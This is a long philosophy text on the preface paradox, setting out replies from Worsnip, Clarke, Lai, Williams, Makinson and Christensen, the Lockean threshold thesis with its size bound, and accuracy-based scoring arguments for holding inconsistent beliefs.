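Alex Worsnip argued in 2016 that the paradox threatens closure even if belief and credence are entirely different states, although these calculations may suggest that it arises only if belief is just high credence. Suppose that an author makes 459 claims and that no level of credence settles what she should believe. If she may believe each claim, closure still permits her to believe that all of them are true, even though her credence that they are is only about 0.01. Objecting to this requires only a weak norm connecting belief and credence, such as that nobody should believe outright what she thinks is almost certainly false. This norm doesn't say what belief is or how much credence is enough for it.

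According to Worsnip, the only way to avoid the problem is to equate belief with credence 1. He thinks this view is unsustainable, and Roorda's objections to it apply here too.

*The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* (2024) gives a version that replaces closure under conjunction with modus ponens, which infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q". One such argument starts from the logical truth that if the book's first claim, s1, is true, then if s2 is true, and so on up to the last claim, sn, the whole book is true. The author believes s1, so modus ponens removes the first condition. After she does this for all n claims, she believes that her book contains no errors. Anyone who rejects closure under conjunction to avoid the paradox must therefore also restrict how far people can extend their beliefs by modus ponens.

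Mark Kaplan keeps closure and accepts the result. Dellsén explains in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance* that Kaplan separates belief from confidence and takes belief to be roughly what a person would assert if her only aim were to assert the truth. On this view, the author can believe that her book is free of errors while being almost sure that it isn't. In David Christensen's example, she also knows that anyone who writes an error-free history book will win a large prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car. By closure, she should then be prepared to believe that she will soon be driving one. Few people would call that belief rational, and separating belief from confidence doesn't make it more reasonable.

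### Believing only that an error is probable

The simplest way to make the author consistent is to weaken the preface. A. R. Lacey proposed in 1970 that modesty requires her to say only that there are probably errors in the book, and Ryan would allow her to say only that there might be. This makes her consistent because the statements s1 to sn could all be true even if it was probable that one of them was false. A more recent article, *Beliefs and Probabilities*, similarly treats the body of the book as a statement of belief and the preface as a statement of probability.

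This reply also works for an author who has both thoughts in mind at once, because it does not depend on her forgetting either. Nelkin and Smith also provide a reason for it, since a record of past errors is statistical evidence. But some authors say outright that their books contain errors. Williams quotes the preface to John Passmore's *A Hundred Years of Philosophy*, in which Passmore says he knows the book contains many mistakes but does not know what they are. Williams thinks a strong enough record supports the belief that there is an error, not just that there probably is one. He compares this to telling a nervous friend that the oxygen in the room will not all collect in one corner. Saying only that the event is very unlikely would offer less reassurance than the evidence justifies.

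The evidence of error may also be testimony rather than a record. In Littlejohn's example, a reliable source says that one of the letters is wrong. If every letter turned out to be right, the source's mistake would need an explanation, so Nelkin and Smith have no obvious reason to rule out believing what the source says. The proposal to say "probably" therefore makes an author consistent only when her evidence of error is statistical. Even then, closure allows her to believe that the book has no errors, and she would then believe both that it has none and that it probably has some.

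### Clarke on beliefs that change with context

In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke argues that the author never holds the conflicting beliefs in the same context. On this view, what a person believes depends on which possibilities she is taking seriously. She ranks those possibilities by plausibility and believes p if p is true in all the most plausible ones.

Clarke's example is a historian called Jennifer. While writing about a treaty, she considers different ways history could have gone and rules out those in which the treaty was signed in some other year. When she writes the preface, she also considers the possibility that she has made a mistake somewhere, which she finds more plausible than having written an error-free book. In that context, she believes that the book contains an error. She no longer believes each claim outright, although she may still believe that each is very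 likely to be true.

Clarke supports this with an imaginary exchange after a lecture. Professor Socrates accuses Jennifer of arrogance because, by making so many claims, she has in effect claimed to have made no errors. She replies that she never said that, and that she does not want to retract anything. Clarke finds her reply reasonable and takes this as a sign that her beliefs are consistent, since if they were inconsistent, we would expect her to admit the inconsistency and defend it. But Kyburg's view also explains the reply, because someone who rejects closure can stand by each claim without accepting their conjunction. Jennifer says that she must be wrong about something and then, in the next sentence, that she believes each claim about as strongly as she believes anything. She sounds much more like someone holding both beliefs at once than someone moving between contexts.

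If Jennifer does consider everything together, Clarke has two answers. One is that no one could do this for a whole book, and that works short enough to allow it, such as journal articles, rarely contain such prefaces. But a list of 22 claims, each with a credence of 0.90, fits on a page and already produces the problem.

Clarke's other answer is that even an ideal author should stop believing her claims outright while she thinks about her own fallibility. He compares her to someone who hears from one expert that basketball team A will not win tonight's game and from another that team B will not, though draws are extremely rare. That person should clearly not believe both experts and also believe that one of the teams will win. But this case has only two claims, so the news that one of them is probably wrong counts heavily against each. With 459 claims, each with probability 0.99, the same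 kind of news barely lowers the probability of any of them.

Clarke must also say that the quiz player stops believing that Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan when she adds that one of her answers is wrong, even though she would give the same answer if asked again. Hong accepts a similar drawback for knowledge in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, arguing that the best way to keep closure is to say that people do not know much in any one context.

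Kauss (2021), in *Context-sensitivity and the Preface Paradox for credence*, raises a related problem about certainty. It seems reasonable for people to be certain of many everyday things, such as their address or where they parked. If someone is certain of each of these, coherence requires her to have credence 0 that at least one of them is false. But she knows that she has been wrong about such things before, so a small positive credence seems more reasonable. Kauss concludes that an approach like Clarke's does not solve this version as it stands. This matters for Clarke, who elsewhere equates outright belief with credence 1 in a context. Those who think that nobody should be certain of everyday facts can avoid Kauss's paradox, but they still face Makinson's.

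### Lai on fragmented beliefs

Lai (2025) argues in *Fragmentation and the preface paradox* that the author is consistent whether or not her beliefs form a single system. Many philosophers think that people store their beliefs in separate fragments, which guide them in different situations. This would explain why someone can fail to recall a television character's name and yet recognise it immediately. It would also explain why someone whose classes have been cancelled because of a storm might go to the gym and realise only on arriving that it is closed too.

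If the author's beliefs are fragmented in this way, Lai argues, the demand for consistency does not apply to her, because it assumes a unified system of beliefs. If her beliefs are unified, she can survey all her claims and the evidence for them at once, so she has no good reason to believe that one of the claims is false. Lai compares her to someone whose book has only two sentences. If he clearly remembers both sentences and his reasons for them, it would be absurd for him to add that the book contains an error.

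The argument about fragmented beliefs shows at most that the author is not to blame. Her beliefs still cannot all be true, even if she keeps them in separate fragments. The argument also does not help with the quiz player, who gives her answers and her remark about them in the same conversation.

The argument about unified beliefs is wrong about the two-sentence book. If its author has credence 0.99 in each sentence, his credence that the book contains an error is about 0.02, so he should not say that it does. For an author with 459 such claims, that credence is 0.99. The two credences differ because of the number of claims. A perfect memory would not change either one, because an author who could recall every document she had used would still know that some documents are forged or mistaken.

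Lai replies that if remote possibilities of error counted against the author's claims, nobody could rationally believe even that there is still furniture in the room they just left. But a small chance of error in each claim need not prevent the author from believing it. In the preface, she acknowledges only that many small chances add up.

### Williams on believing that one of your other beliefs is false

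Some replies to Makinson rely on the author having a definite list of claims. Simon Evnine, for example, points out that someone can believe one of her beliefs is false without having an accurate list of them. Doris Olin objects to examples like the quiz on different grounds. If closure holds and the quiz player combines her other 195 answers with her remark, she is justified in believing that the capital of Afghanistan is not Kabul, even though she is also justified in believing that it is.

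Williams avoids both difficulties with a version he calls Modesty. You have often discovered that some of your beliefs were false, so you now believe "my beliefs, excluding this one, include at least one that is false". You do not need a list of your beliefs to think this, because "my beliefs" refers to whatever beliefs you actually have. Your beliefs are then inconsistent, because if Modesty is true, at least one of the others is false.

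Olin's argument no longer works, because to derive a contradiction you would have to know all your other beliefs except one and see what follows from them together with Modesty. Nobody can do that, because people have far too many beliefs, and many are unconscious or last only a moment. Williams can therefore grant that closure holds for consequences a person recognises and still conclude that rationality requires inconsistent beliefs. He adds that such inconsistency is much less bad than believing both p and not-p, where one of the two beliefs must be false and any evidence for one is evidence against the other. In a large set that includes Modesty, all but one of the beliefs may be true.

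Modesty also makes Clarke's reply harder to accept. On Clarke's view, someone who seriously considers that any of her beliefs might be the false one would have to stop believing almost everything while she was thinking about it. Lai cannot use fragmentation to get around Modesty either, since Modesty is about a person's beliefs in all the fragments.

Williams more tentatively discusses a variant in which the belief that at least one of your beliefs is false also applies to itself. If it were false, all your beliefs would be true, including this one, so he concludes that it must be true. Olin had noticed a problem with beliefs of this kind. If all your other beliefs were true, this one would be true if and only if it were false, much like the sentence "this sentence is false". The version that excludes itself avoids this problem, because it is false if all your other beliefs are true.

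But modesty does not rule out the proposal to say "probably". The evidence that one of your beliefs is false is a record of past mistakes, which is statistical evidence. Those who agree with Nelkin that statistics alone never justify outright belief can therefore say that you should believe only that one of your beliefs is almost certainly false.

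## The Lockean thesis, the inconsistencies it allows and the use of deduction

The Lockean thesis is the view that it is rational to believe a proposition just when one's rational credence in it reaches a threshold t. On this view, an author who is almost certain that her book contains an error may believe that it does, whereas Nelkin would let her say only that it almost certainly does. If t is 0.95, an author with 59 independent claims, each at that credence, may believe every one of them and also that at least one is false.

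Richard Foley named the thesis in 1992 after John Locke, who wrote in the seventeenth century about matching one's assent to the probability of a claim. In Foley's version, it is rational to believe something exactly when it is rational to be confident enough in it for one's attitude to count as belief. The idea that this allows inconsistency is older. Makinson finds a version of it in a two-page note that Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929. Ramsey held that it is self-contradictory to assert several claims and add that one of them is false, but that a person can be nearly certain of each claim and nearly certain that one is false.

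### Foley's case for inconsistent beliefs

Foley compared lottery tickets with furniture to show that a ban on inconsistency would force people to give up most of their ordinary beliefs. He also argued that someone can know that her beliefs contain an error without having a better set to replace them. An investor who spreads her savings over fifty companies knows that putting everything into the best performer would earn more. Spreading the money is still sensible, because she can't tell which company that will be. Similarly, a person with inconsistent beliefs can't be right about everything, but she may reasonably accept that if she wants many true beliefs and few false ones.

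Foley thought that people who know that a set of their beliefs is inconsistent should not use the whole set as evidence for something else. A belief can therefore be rational even if it can't be used as a premise in every argument. He also thought that people need outright beliefs as well as credences, partly because a history book or repair manual that attached a degree of confidence to every sentence would be nearly unusable.

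The Lockean thesis is a norm for rational belief. A separate claim, often called the threshold view, is that believing something just is having a credence in it of at least t. Suppose a father has credence 0.2 that his son is innocent of a crime but believes it all the same. This is impossible on the threshold view, but possible and irrational on the Lockean thesis. Or suppose a juror has a rational credence of 0.95 in the son's guilt, above the threshold, and hasn't made up her mind. On the threshold view she already believes he is guilty, whereas the Lockean thesis implies only that it would be rational for her to believe it. Foley proposed both, but someone can accept the Lockean thesis and still regard belief as a separate state of mind from credence.

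### How many beliefs an inconsistency needs

The Lockean thesis does not excuse every inconsistency. Call 1 minus a person's credence in a proposition her doubt about it, and take n propositions that cannot all be true. In every possible case at least one of them is false, so the number of false ones she should expect is at least 1. That expected number is the sum of her doubts, because each proposition adds its own probability of being false. If her credences are coherent, then:

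(1 − cr(p₁)) + (1 − cr(p₂)) + … + (1 − cr(pₙ)) ≥ 1

If coherent credences in n jointly inconsistent propositions are all at least t, each doubt (1 minus the credence) is at most 1 − t, and the doubts sum to at most n(1 − t). The doubts must also sum to at least 1, because at least one of the propositions is false. So n(1 − t) ≥ 1, or n ≥ 1/(1 − t), which is the size bound.

| Threshold t | 1/(1 − t) | Fewest beliefs that can be jointly inconsistent | Fewest in a preface case with independent claims, each with credence t |
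|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 460 |

The last column counts the author's claims plus her belief that she has made an error. Its values are higher than the bound because independent errors can occur together. The bound is reached when exactly one of the beliefs is false. For example, someone might have credence 0.9 that the number of people alive now does not end in 0, credence 0.9 that it does not end in 1, and so on up to 9. With a threshold of 0.9, she may believe all ten claims, although exactly one of them must be false. No set of nine beliefs could be inconsistent at that threshold.

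If a person's credences are coherent, two of their beliefs can be jointly inconsistent only if the threshold t is at most 1/2. With any higher threshold, they cannot believe both p and not-p. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, require a threshold above 1/2 because it is more reasonable to believe a statement than its negation. Three beliefs can be jointly inconsistent only if t is at most 2/3. A person with coherent credences and a threshold of 0.9 therefore cannot hold all three of the earlier beliefs, that a shelf holds ten books, that at least six are novels and that at least five are not.

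In 1999, James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens systematically worked out which inconsistencies each threshold allows. The bound applies to every inconsistent group within a person's beliefs, so having a thousand unrelated beliefs does not excuse believing both p and not-p. Reaching the minimum size does not by itself excuse an inconsistent group either, because a person who believes 100 claims that cannot all be true may simply be overconfident about half of them. But if the group is too small for her threshold t, she either has incoherent credences or believes something with a credence below t.

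In some situations, Lockean beliefs are both consistent and closed under deduction. Suppose a doctor considers four possible diagnoses, A to D, with credences 0.60, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.03, and her threshold is 0.9. She may believe "A or B", which has credence 0.92. Any other claim that reaches 0.9 must allow for both A and B, so it follows from "A or B", and she can also believe any conjunction of these claims. If her credences were 0.50, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.08, she could believe "A, B or C" at 0.92 and "A, B or D" at 0.90, but not their conjunction, "A or B", which has credence 0.82.

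Flaminio and colleagues prove the general condition for cases like these, which have finitely many possibilities, each with a probability above zero. There must be a strongest belief, and each possibility it leaves open must be more probable than all the possibilities it excludes combined. In the first example, B has credence 0.32 and the excluded diagnoses have a combined credence of 0.08. In a fair lottery, the condition fails if the person believes anything about which ticket will win, because each excluded ticket is as likely to win as each ticket left open.

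### Christensen on the force of deductive arguments

Pollock's objection to Kyburg, that deduction seems to have little use without closure, also applies to the Lockean thesis. Dellsén gives the example of a scholar who shows an author that several claims in her book together entail something controversial. It would be outrageous for the author to agree that they entail it, keep all the claims and still deny the conclusion. Yet if nothing requires her to combine her beliefs, it is unclear what would be wrong with this.

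David Christensen argued in 2004 that coherent credences already explain the use of deduction. According to a review of his book *Putting Logic in its Place* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he first uses examples to show that rationality does not require beliefs to be consistent and closed under deduction. He then argues that the reasons philosophers give for such a requirement support only a requirement that degrees of confidence be probabilistically coherent.

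Suppose the author relies on three independent claims, each with credence 0.9. Her credence that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If the claims entail the conclusion, its denial can be true only if at least one of them is false, so her credence in the denial can be no higher than 0.271. She must give up the denial or become less confident in some of the claims. The scholar's argument has therefore changed what she may believe, without relying on closure.

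The philosopher Ernest Adams had given a more general rule, which does not assume independence. As Adams and Levine state it, the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion (its probability of being false) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. This is because the conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

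The traveller who expects to be home at noon might rely on five premises, including that her flight will land on time and that her car will start. If she has credence 0.98 in each, her doubts are 0.02 each and sum to 0.10, so her credence in being home at noon must be at least 0.90. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, which is only slightly above the rule's minimum. She may believe the conclusion if the threshold is 0.9, but the rule does not guarantee this if the threshold is 0.95. To guarantee a credence of 0.95 from ten premises held with equal confidence, she would need credence of at least 0.995 in each.

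Only the number of premises and how doubtful they are matter under the rule, not the number of steps in the argument. If the reasoning is valid, a long proof transfers no more doubt to its conclusion than a short one from the same premises. A person who might have made a mistake in the proof has an extra source of doubt.

The size bound is a special case of Adams's rule. Premises that cannot all be true entail a contradiction, which is certain to be false, so the doubts about those premises must sum to at least 1.

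### Two objections to Christensen's reply

Dellsén thinks the reply fails in two ways, even if the Lockean thesis is true. The limit on the author's credence in her denial rises with the number of premises. If her credence in each premise is 0.9, the limit is 0.271 for three premises, about 0.65 for ten and about 0.90 for 22. With 22 or more premises, a threshold of 0.9 would allow her to believe all of them and also something that contradicts them. Dellsén finds this combination of beliefs objectionable however many premises there are, and finds it implausible that arguments should lose their force at some "magic" number of premises.

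But they lose it gradually, as the limit rises, and only the verdict about outright belief changes at a particular point. If the denial is only that at least one of the 22 claims is false, it is the same statement an author makes in her preface. Anyone who says that believing it alongside the claims must be a mistake is assuming that the author in the preface paradox can't be rational.

Dellsén's other objection is harder to answer. If the author has credence 0.94 in each of two independent premises and sees that they jointly entail a conclusion, her credence in the conclusion may be only 0.94², or about 0.88. With a threshold of 0.9, she should believe both premises but not the conclusion. She can't believe the conclusion's negation either, so her beliefs are consistent, but it is odd to accept both premises of a simple valid argument and suspend judgement on its conclusion.

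Anyone who adopts the Lockean thesis has to accept such cases. Allowing closure for arguments with two premises would not solve the problem, because by repeating such arguments the author would again come to believe that her entire book is true.

### Makinson on conjunction as a "lossy" rule

By 2012, Makinson thought one lesson of the paradoxes was that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, but he did not want to abandon conjunction. Kyburg had joked that people who insist on conjoining their beliefs in every context suffer from "conjunctivitis". Makinson compared conjunction to compressing a digital image. Each compression loses a little detail, which is tolerable if the original is sharp and the image is not compressed too often.

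The doubt about "p and q" equals the doubt about p plus the doubt about q, minus the doubt about "p or q". We subtract the last term because the first two both include the cases in which p and q are false together. For two claims at 0.98, the doubt about the conjunction is at most 0.04, and it is 0.02 if they are false in exactly the same cases. Makinson advises conjoining sparingly and starting from premises well above the threshold.

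He contrasts conjunction with another rule of classical logic, which lets one add information to a premise. When the premises are uncertain, a single use of that rule can take a conclusion from highly probable to impossible. An animal known only to be a bird very probably flies, but if one also knows that it is a penguin, the probability is zero. Conjunction can't do this, since two claims that each have a probability above 0.5 must have some chance of being true together.

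Makinson considers other ways to keep conjunction. One is to treat every accepted claim as certain until something forces its withdrawal. This appealed to some computer scientists because it needs little bookkeeping, but applying it without restriction brings the lottery paradox back. A more mathematical proposal requires only that the conclusion's probability can be brought as close to 1 as one likes by bringing the premises' probabilities close enough to 1. Conjunction passes this test for any fixed number of premises. But the test provides no point at which to stop conjoining, and Makinson objects that it too leaves the lottery paradox in place.

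He also suggests two conditions for tolerating a known inconsistency. The smallest inconsistent group of beliefs should be large, and removing the inconsistency should have significant drawbacks. The beliefs about the bookshelf meet neither condition, since there are only three of them and one can count the books. The beliefs in a long history book meet both. Its author could recheck every claim, and Makinson thinks she should keep doing so while the effort is bearable, but each round takes time from other work and finds fewer errors. Even suspending judgement about lottery tickets can be harmful. Someone who refuses to believe that a friend's tickets will lose may say nothing while the friend spends himself into bankruptcy.

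These conditions don't set an exact threshold. Makinson compares choosing one to choosing a significance level in statistics, which is partly a convention. He finds the lottery example much less convincing with a dozen tickets, or even a hundred, than with a million. Here he is more cautious than a Lockean with a threshold of 0.9, who may allow an inconsistency among only ten beliefs.

### Why a contradiction does not spread

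In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If it is raining, then either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. If it is also not raining, the moon must be made of cheese. Someone with inconsistent beliefs might therefore seem committed to believing everything.

The last step of this argument uses two premises, "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" and "it is not raining". A person with coherent credences and a threshold above 1/2 can't believe both that it is raining and that it is not, so she can't get both premises this way. In a larger inconsistent set, the absurd conclusion follows only from many beliefs together. A conclusion that follows from a single belief is at least as probable as that belief, so it doesn't cause this problem.

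Adams's rule stops the contradiction from spreading in the case of the assistant with 500 answers. The assistant's 501 claims are inconsistent, so they entail everything, including that the moon is made of cheese. But each of the 500 answers has a doubt of 0.01, and the remark that some are wrong has a doubt of about 0.007. These sum to about 5.007, far above 1, so the rule gives the conclusion no minimum credence above zero. The assistant can still reason from smaller groups of answers, since a conclusion from any ten of them must have a credence of at least 0.90. Kyburg's outright ban on conjunction would also stop the contradiction from spreading, but it would rule out many useful conclusions of this kind.

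Refusing to conjoin beliefs does not prevent a pair of contradictory beliefs if other rules of deduction remain unrestricted. *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox* derives such a pair by repeated modus ponens. Suppose a writer believes each of the 59 claims in her book, but also believes that at least one is false. This last belief is equivalent to "if claim 59 is true, at least one of the other 58 is false", where "if p then q" means only that p is false or q is true. She believes claim 59, so she may conclude that at least one of the other 58 is false. She may repeat this step, removing one claim at a time, until she believes that claim 1 is false, although she also believes that it is true.

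Each use of modus ponens has two premises, and its conclusion can be less probable than either of them, as with conjunction. If the claims are independent and she has credence 0.95 in each, her credence that at least one of the 59 is false is about 0.951. Her credence that at least one of the first 58 is false is about 0.949, so under a threshold of 0.95 she cannot take even the first step. Her credence that at least one is false drops to about 0.40 for the first ten claims and to 0.05 for claim 1 alone.

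The paper restricts both rules rather than rejecting them, by analogy with conflicting duties. In its example, a therapist advises Laura, a perfectionist historian, to leave one deliberate mistake in her new book. She has good reason to follow the advice, but for each important claim, she also has good reason not to make the mistake there. Logicians who study obligation already have ways to limit what follows from conflicting duties, and the paper applies a similar limit to beliefs. It keeps the half of the Lockean thesis on which high credence is sufficient for rational belief, and drops the half on which it is necessary.

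### Consistency as a standard for what one accepts

Dellsén agrees that the author may have inconsistent beliefs, but thinks that the demand for consistency applies to acceptance, which the philosopher Jonathan Cohen distinguished from belief. To accept a claim in Cohen's sense is to adopt a policy of treating it as given in some context. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while working on the case, whatever she privately thinks. Acceptance is voluntary and does not require confidence. Kyburg also used the word "acceptance", but he tied it to probability and to the stakes of a decision.

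Dellsén proposes that consistency and closure govern what a person accepts when she is trying to understand a particular phenomenon. An explanation that relies on inconsistent claims must include at least one falsehood, and someone who can't draw conclusions from the claims in her explanation has a poor grasp of how they fit together. This accounts for the force of the scholar's challenge to the author. If the author's explanation entails something she can't accept as part of it, she has to change the explanation.

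In his example, a historian writes a book about European emigration to North America. To explain why people emigrated, she treats the claims in the book as given, and she must be prepared to treat their conjunction as given too, though she need not believe it. Her admission in the preface that the book contains errors doesn't help explain emigration, so she doesn't accept it for that purpose. For the same reason, she doesn't have to accept that she will win a prize for an error-free book and buy a sports car.

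This explains why people expect a theory to be consistent without expecting the same of everything its author believes. But it depends on separating the preface from the subject of the book. If the historian were writing about how often historians make mistakes, and used her own book as an example, the admission would be part of what she was trying to explain. She would then have to leave out the admission or some of her claims, even though the evidence for them might be as good as before. The proposal also hardly applies to the assistant with 500 answers, since answers to unrelated questions do not form an explanation of anything. The assistant's answers and its remark could all be rational beliefs, as the Lockean thesis also implies.

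### Objections to any threshold

Even those who accept that inconsistent beliefs can be rational may doubt that a threshold decides which beliefs are rational. It seems arbitrary that a credence of 0.901 should be enough and 0.899 should not. Foley answered that belief is vague in the way baldness is. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men clearly are bald. Other philosophers derive a threshold from the value of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones.

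Because the threshold for belief is vague, it could fall anywhere in a wide range, and where it falls affects which inconsistencies the Lockean thesis allows. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argued in 2016 that belief is "weak", meaning that a person can believe something with fairly low confidence. Someone may say that she thinks it will rain when she is far from sure. Suppose that a confidence of 0.6 is enough for belief, and that a race has only three runners, all equally good. Each horse has a 2/3 chance of losing, so a person may believe of each that it will not win, while knowing that one of them will. Most people would find that absurd. A Lockean who wants to allow the preface author's inconsistency but not this one needs a threshold above 2/3.

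Another doubt is whether the threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a cook has credence 0.98 that a sauce contains no peanuts. She will eat it herself, but she will read the label before serving it to a guest with a severe allergy. Perhaps the threshold rose above 0.98 when the guest arrived, so she no longer believes that the sauce is safe. In that case, she lost the belief without any change in her evidence. By the same reasoning, if the assistant's threshold rose from 0.99 to 0.999 because someone's life depended on its answers, it should no longer believe any of them.

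Alternatively, the cook may still believe that the sauce contains no peanuts, but check because a 2 percent chance of serious harm is too high. This keeps the threshold fixed, but her credence, rather than her belief, explains her decision. Dellsén thinks all practical decisions work like this. His example is someone who chooses a seafood restaurant on the off chance that it serves clams, without believing that it does.

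If credences settle every decision, it is unclear why people need outright beliefs. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey concluded that they don't, and that rationality requires only credences that obey the probability axioms. On his view, the paradoxes don't arise, because there are no outright beliefs to be inconsistent. Foley's reply about books and manuals gives outright belief a use in communication, but a rough convention about how sure people should be before they say something without qualification might serve the same purpose.

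Bob's two lottery tickets raise the opposite doubt, that credence leaves out something belief requires. His beliefs that he lost each lottery are equally probable, so on the Lockean thesis either both are rational or neither is. If Nelkin and Smith are right that only the belief based on the broadcast is rational, no threshold below 1 is sufficient for rational belief. But on their views it is also irrational to believe that 100 coins will not all land heads, so the example is not decisive against the thesis.

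How serious a fault inconsistency is depends partly on whether belief is more than high credence. Suppose two people both have credence 0.9 in each of the ten claims about the last digit of the world's population. One has a threshold for belief of 0.9 and believes all ten, while the other has a threshold of 0.95 and believes none. If belief is just high credence, they see the world the same way and differ only in which credences count as beliefs, so it is hard to see how only the first could be irrational. If belief is a separate state, the first person is committed to ten claims that cannot all be true, and there is more to criticise.

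## Accuracy as a reason to hold inconsistent beliefs

Foley compared someone with inconsistent beliefs to an investor who spreads her savings because she can't tell which company will do best. Later philosophers turned this comparison into a calculation by awarding points for true beliefs, deducting points for false ones, and asking which set of beliefs a person should expect to score highest. For large lotteries and long books, that set is often inconsistent.

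### Points for truth and penalties for error

William James wrote in the 1890s that people have two aims in belief, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Believing everything would fully achieve the first aim and believing nothing would fully achieve the second, so a sensible person has to balance them. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, gives each aim a weight. A true belief gains R points, a false belief loses W points, and suspending judgement scores 0. The score of a set of beliefs is the sum of its members' scores.

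Dr. Truthlove, the character in the title, loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She is in the same position as Makinson's author. She knows that at least one of her beliefs is false and at least one is true, because either the preface is right or the whole book is. She therefore can't tell, just from knowing that she has made an error, whether she has struck a good balance between true and false beliefs.

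Suppose her credence in a proposition is c. If she believes it, she has a probability of c of earning R points and a probability of 1 − c of losing W points, so her expected score is:

cR − (1 − c)W

If a true belief earns R points and a false one loses W, believing a claim with credence c has a higher expected score than suspending judgement, which scores 0, when c is greater than W/(R + W). If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 9, a person should expect to gain by believing any claim in which her credence is above 0.9. If a false belief loses only 1.5 points, the threshold is 0.6. The calculation leads to the Lockean thesis and explains where its threshold comes from.

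Carl Hempel scored beliefs in a similar way in 1962, with R and W both equal to 1. According to Dorst's *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), Hempel would have arrived at the Lockean thesis if he had not also required beliefs to be closed under deduction, a requirement that does not follow from the scores.

Suppose Clara enters a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, and that she gains R = 1 point for each true belief and loses W = 9 points for each false one. Her credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.99, so she can expect 0.99 − 0.09 = 0.9 points from believing that it will. If she believes this of every ticket and also believes that one will win, 100 of her 101 beliefs are true and one is false, so she scores 100 − 9 = 91 whichever ticket wins.

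She could make her beliefs consistent by suspending judgement about ticket 100. If that ticket wins, all her remaining beliefs are true and she scores 100. If another ticket wins, she has 99 true beliefs and one false one, and scores 90. Her expected score is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, which is 0.9 less than before.

| Clara's beliefs | Score if ticket 100 wins | Score if another ticket wins | Expected score |
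|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket will lose, and one will win | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Tickets 1 to 99 will lose, and one will win | 100 | 90 | 90.1 |
| Tickets 1 to 99 will lose, one will win, and it will be ticket 100 | 101 | 81 | 81.2 |
| One ticket will win | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second set is consistent, but it isn't closed under deduction, because it entails that ticket 100 will win. Adding that belief to satisfy closure would lower Clara's expected score to 81.2. Nelkin and Smith would recommend the last set, if we count only these propositions. It scores 90 points less than the inconsistent set whichever ticket wins.

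With these weights, the assistant's 500 answers and its remark that some are wrong score 451 in total if five answers are wrong. If it withdrew every answer and kept only the remark, it would score 1. Withdrawing the answers would be better only if more than 50 were wrong, which is extremely unlikely if it has credence 0.99 in each and the errors are independent. Giving up the remark instead would lower its expected score by about 0.93.

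### A weaker requirement than consistency

Easwaran and the philosopher Branden Fitelson argued in *Accuracy, Coherence and Evidence* (2015) that consistency is too strong a requirement. They require instead that no rival set of beliefs dominate one's own. One set dominates another if it scores at least as well in every possible case and better in some. If a rival set dominates a person's beliefs, she can know without further evidence that it will score no worse than hers and may score better.

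This requirement rules out believing both p and not-p whenever W is greater than R. If someone believes both that it will rain and that it will not, one belief is true and the other false, so with R = 1 and W = 9 she scores −8 whether or not it rains. Suspending judgement about both would score 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) extends the argument to any two beliefs that cannot both be true, for example that George Eliot wrote more than six novels and that she wrote fewer than four. With the same weights, these beliefs score −8 if one is true and −18 if both are false.

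The requirement also preserves part of closure. Suppose someone believes that Eliot wrote more than six novels, but not that she wrote more than five. If they replaced the first belief with the second, they would score the same unless Eliot wrote exactly six, in which case they would have a true belief instead of a false one. Easwaran concludes that a person must believe whatever follows from any single belief they hold. The argument does not extend to conclusions that follow only from several beliefs together.

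Whether an inconsistent set passes the test can depend on the weights. In a lottery with three tickets, someone who believes that each will lose and that one will win has three true beliefs and one false one. If a true belief adds 1 point and a false one subtracts 1.5, she scores 1.5, which is better than the 1 point she would get for believing only that one ticket will win. If a false belief subtracts 3 points, she scores 0 and the consistent set dominates hers. In general, believing that each of n tickets will lose scores better than suspending judgement about all of them if W is less than (n − 1)R. Apart from ties, this condition gives the same minimum number of beliefs as the size bound.

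No set of beliefs dominates Clara's. Each ticket has some chance of winning, so a set that did at least as well as hers in every case and better in some would have a higher expected score. But no set does, because all her beliefs have credences above 0.9, and dropping any of them or adding one with a credence below 0.9 would lower her expected score. The same reasoning applies to any set that contains exactly the propositions that some probability function puts above the threshold, provided that the function gives every possible case a probability above zero.

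Easwaran uses this result to argue that credences may not be real mental states. On this view, people just have beliefs, and a probability function is a mathematical tool for showing that nothing dominates them. However, some undominated sets of beliefs don't match any probability function. The smallest examples involve four possible cases and particular values of R and W. Daniel Rothschild proved in 2021 that a set always matches a probability function if it also remains undominated when some propositions count for more than others, as long as the ratio of W to R stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear why a person should care how her beliefs would score under weights that aren't hers.

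### Joyce's argument for coherent credences

The test for beliefs follows the pattern of Joyce's argument for credal coherence. Joyce considered a range of measures of inaccuracy. The best known is the Brier score, the sum of squared distances from the truth, which was used earlier for credences in rain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) gives the example of someone with credence 0.7 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 do better however the coin lands:

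| Credences in heads and tails | Brier score if heads | Brier score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

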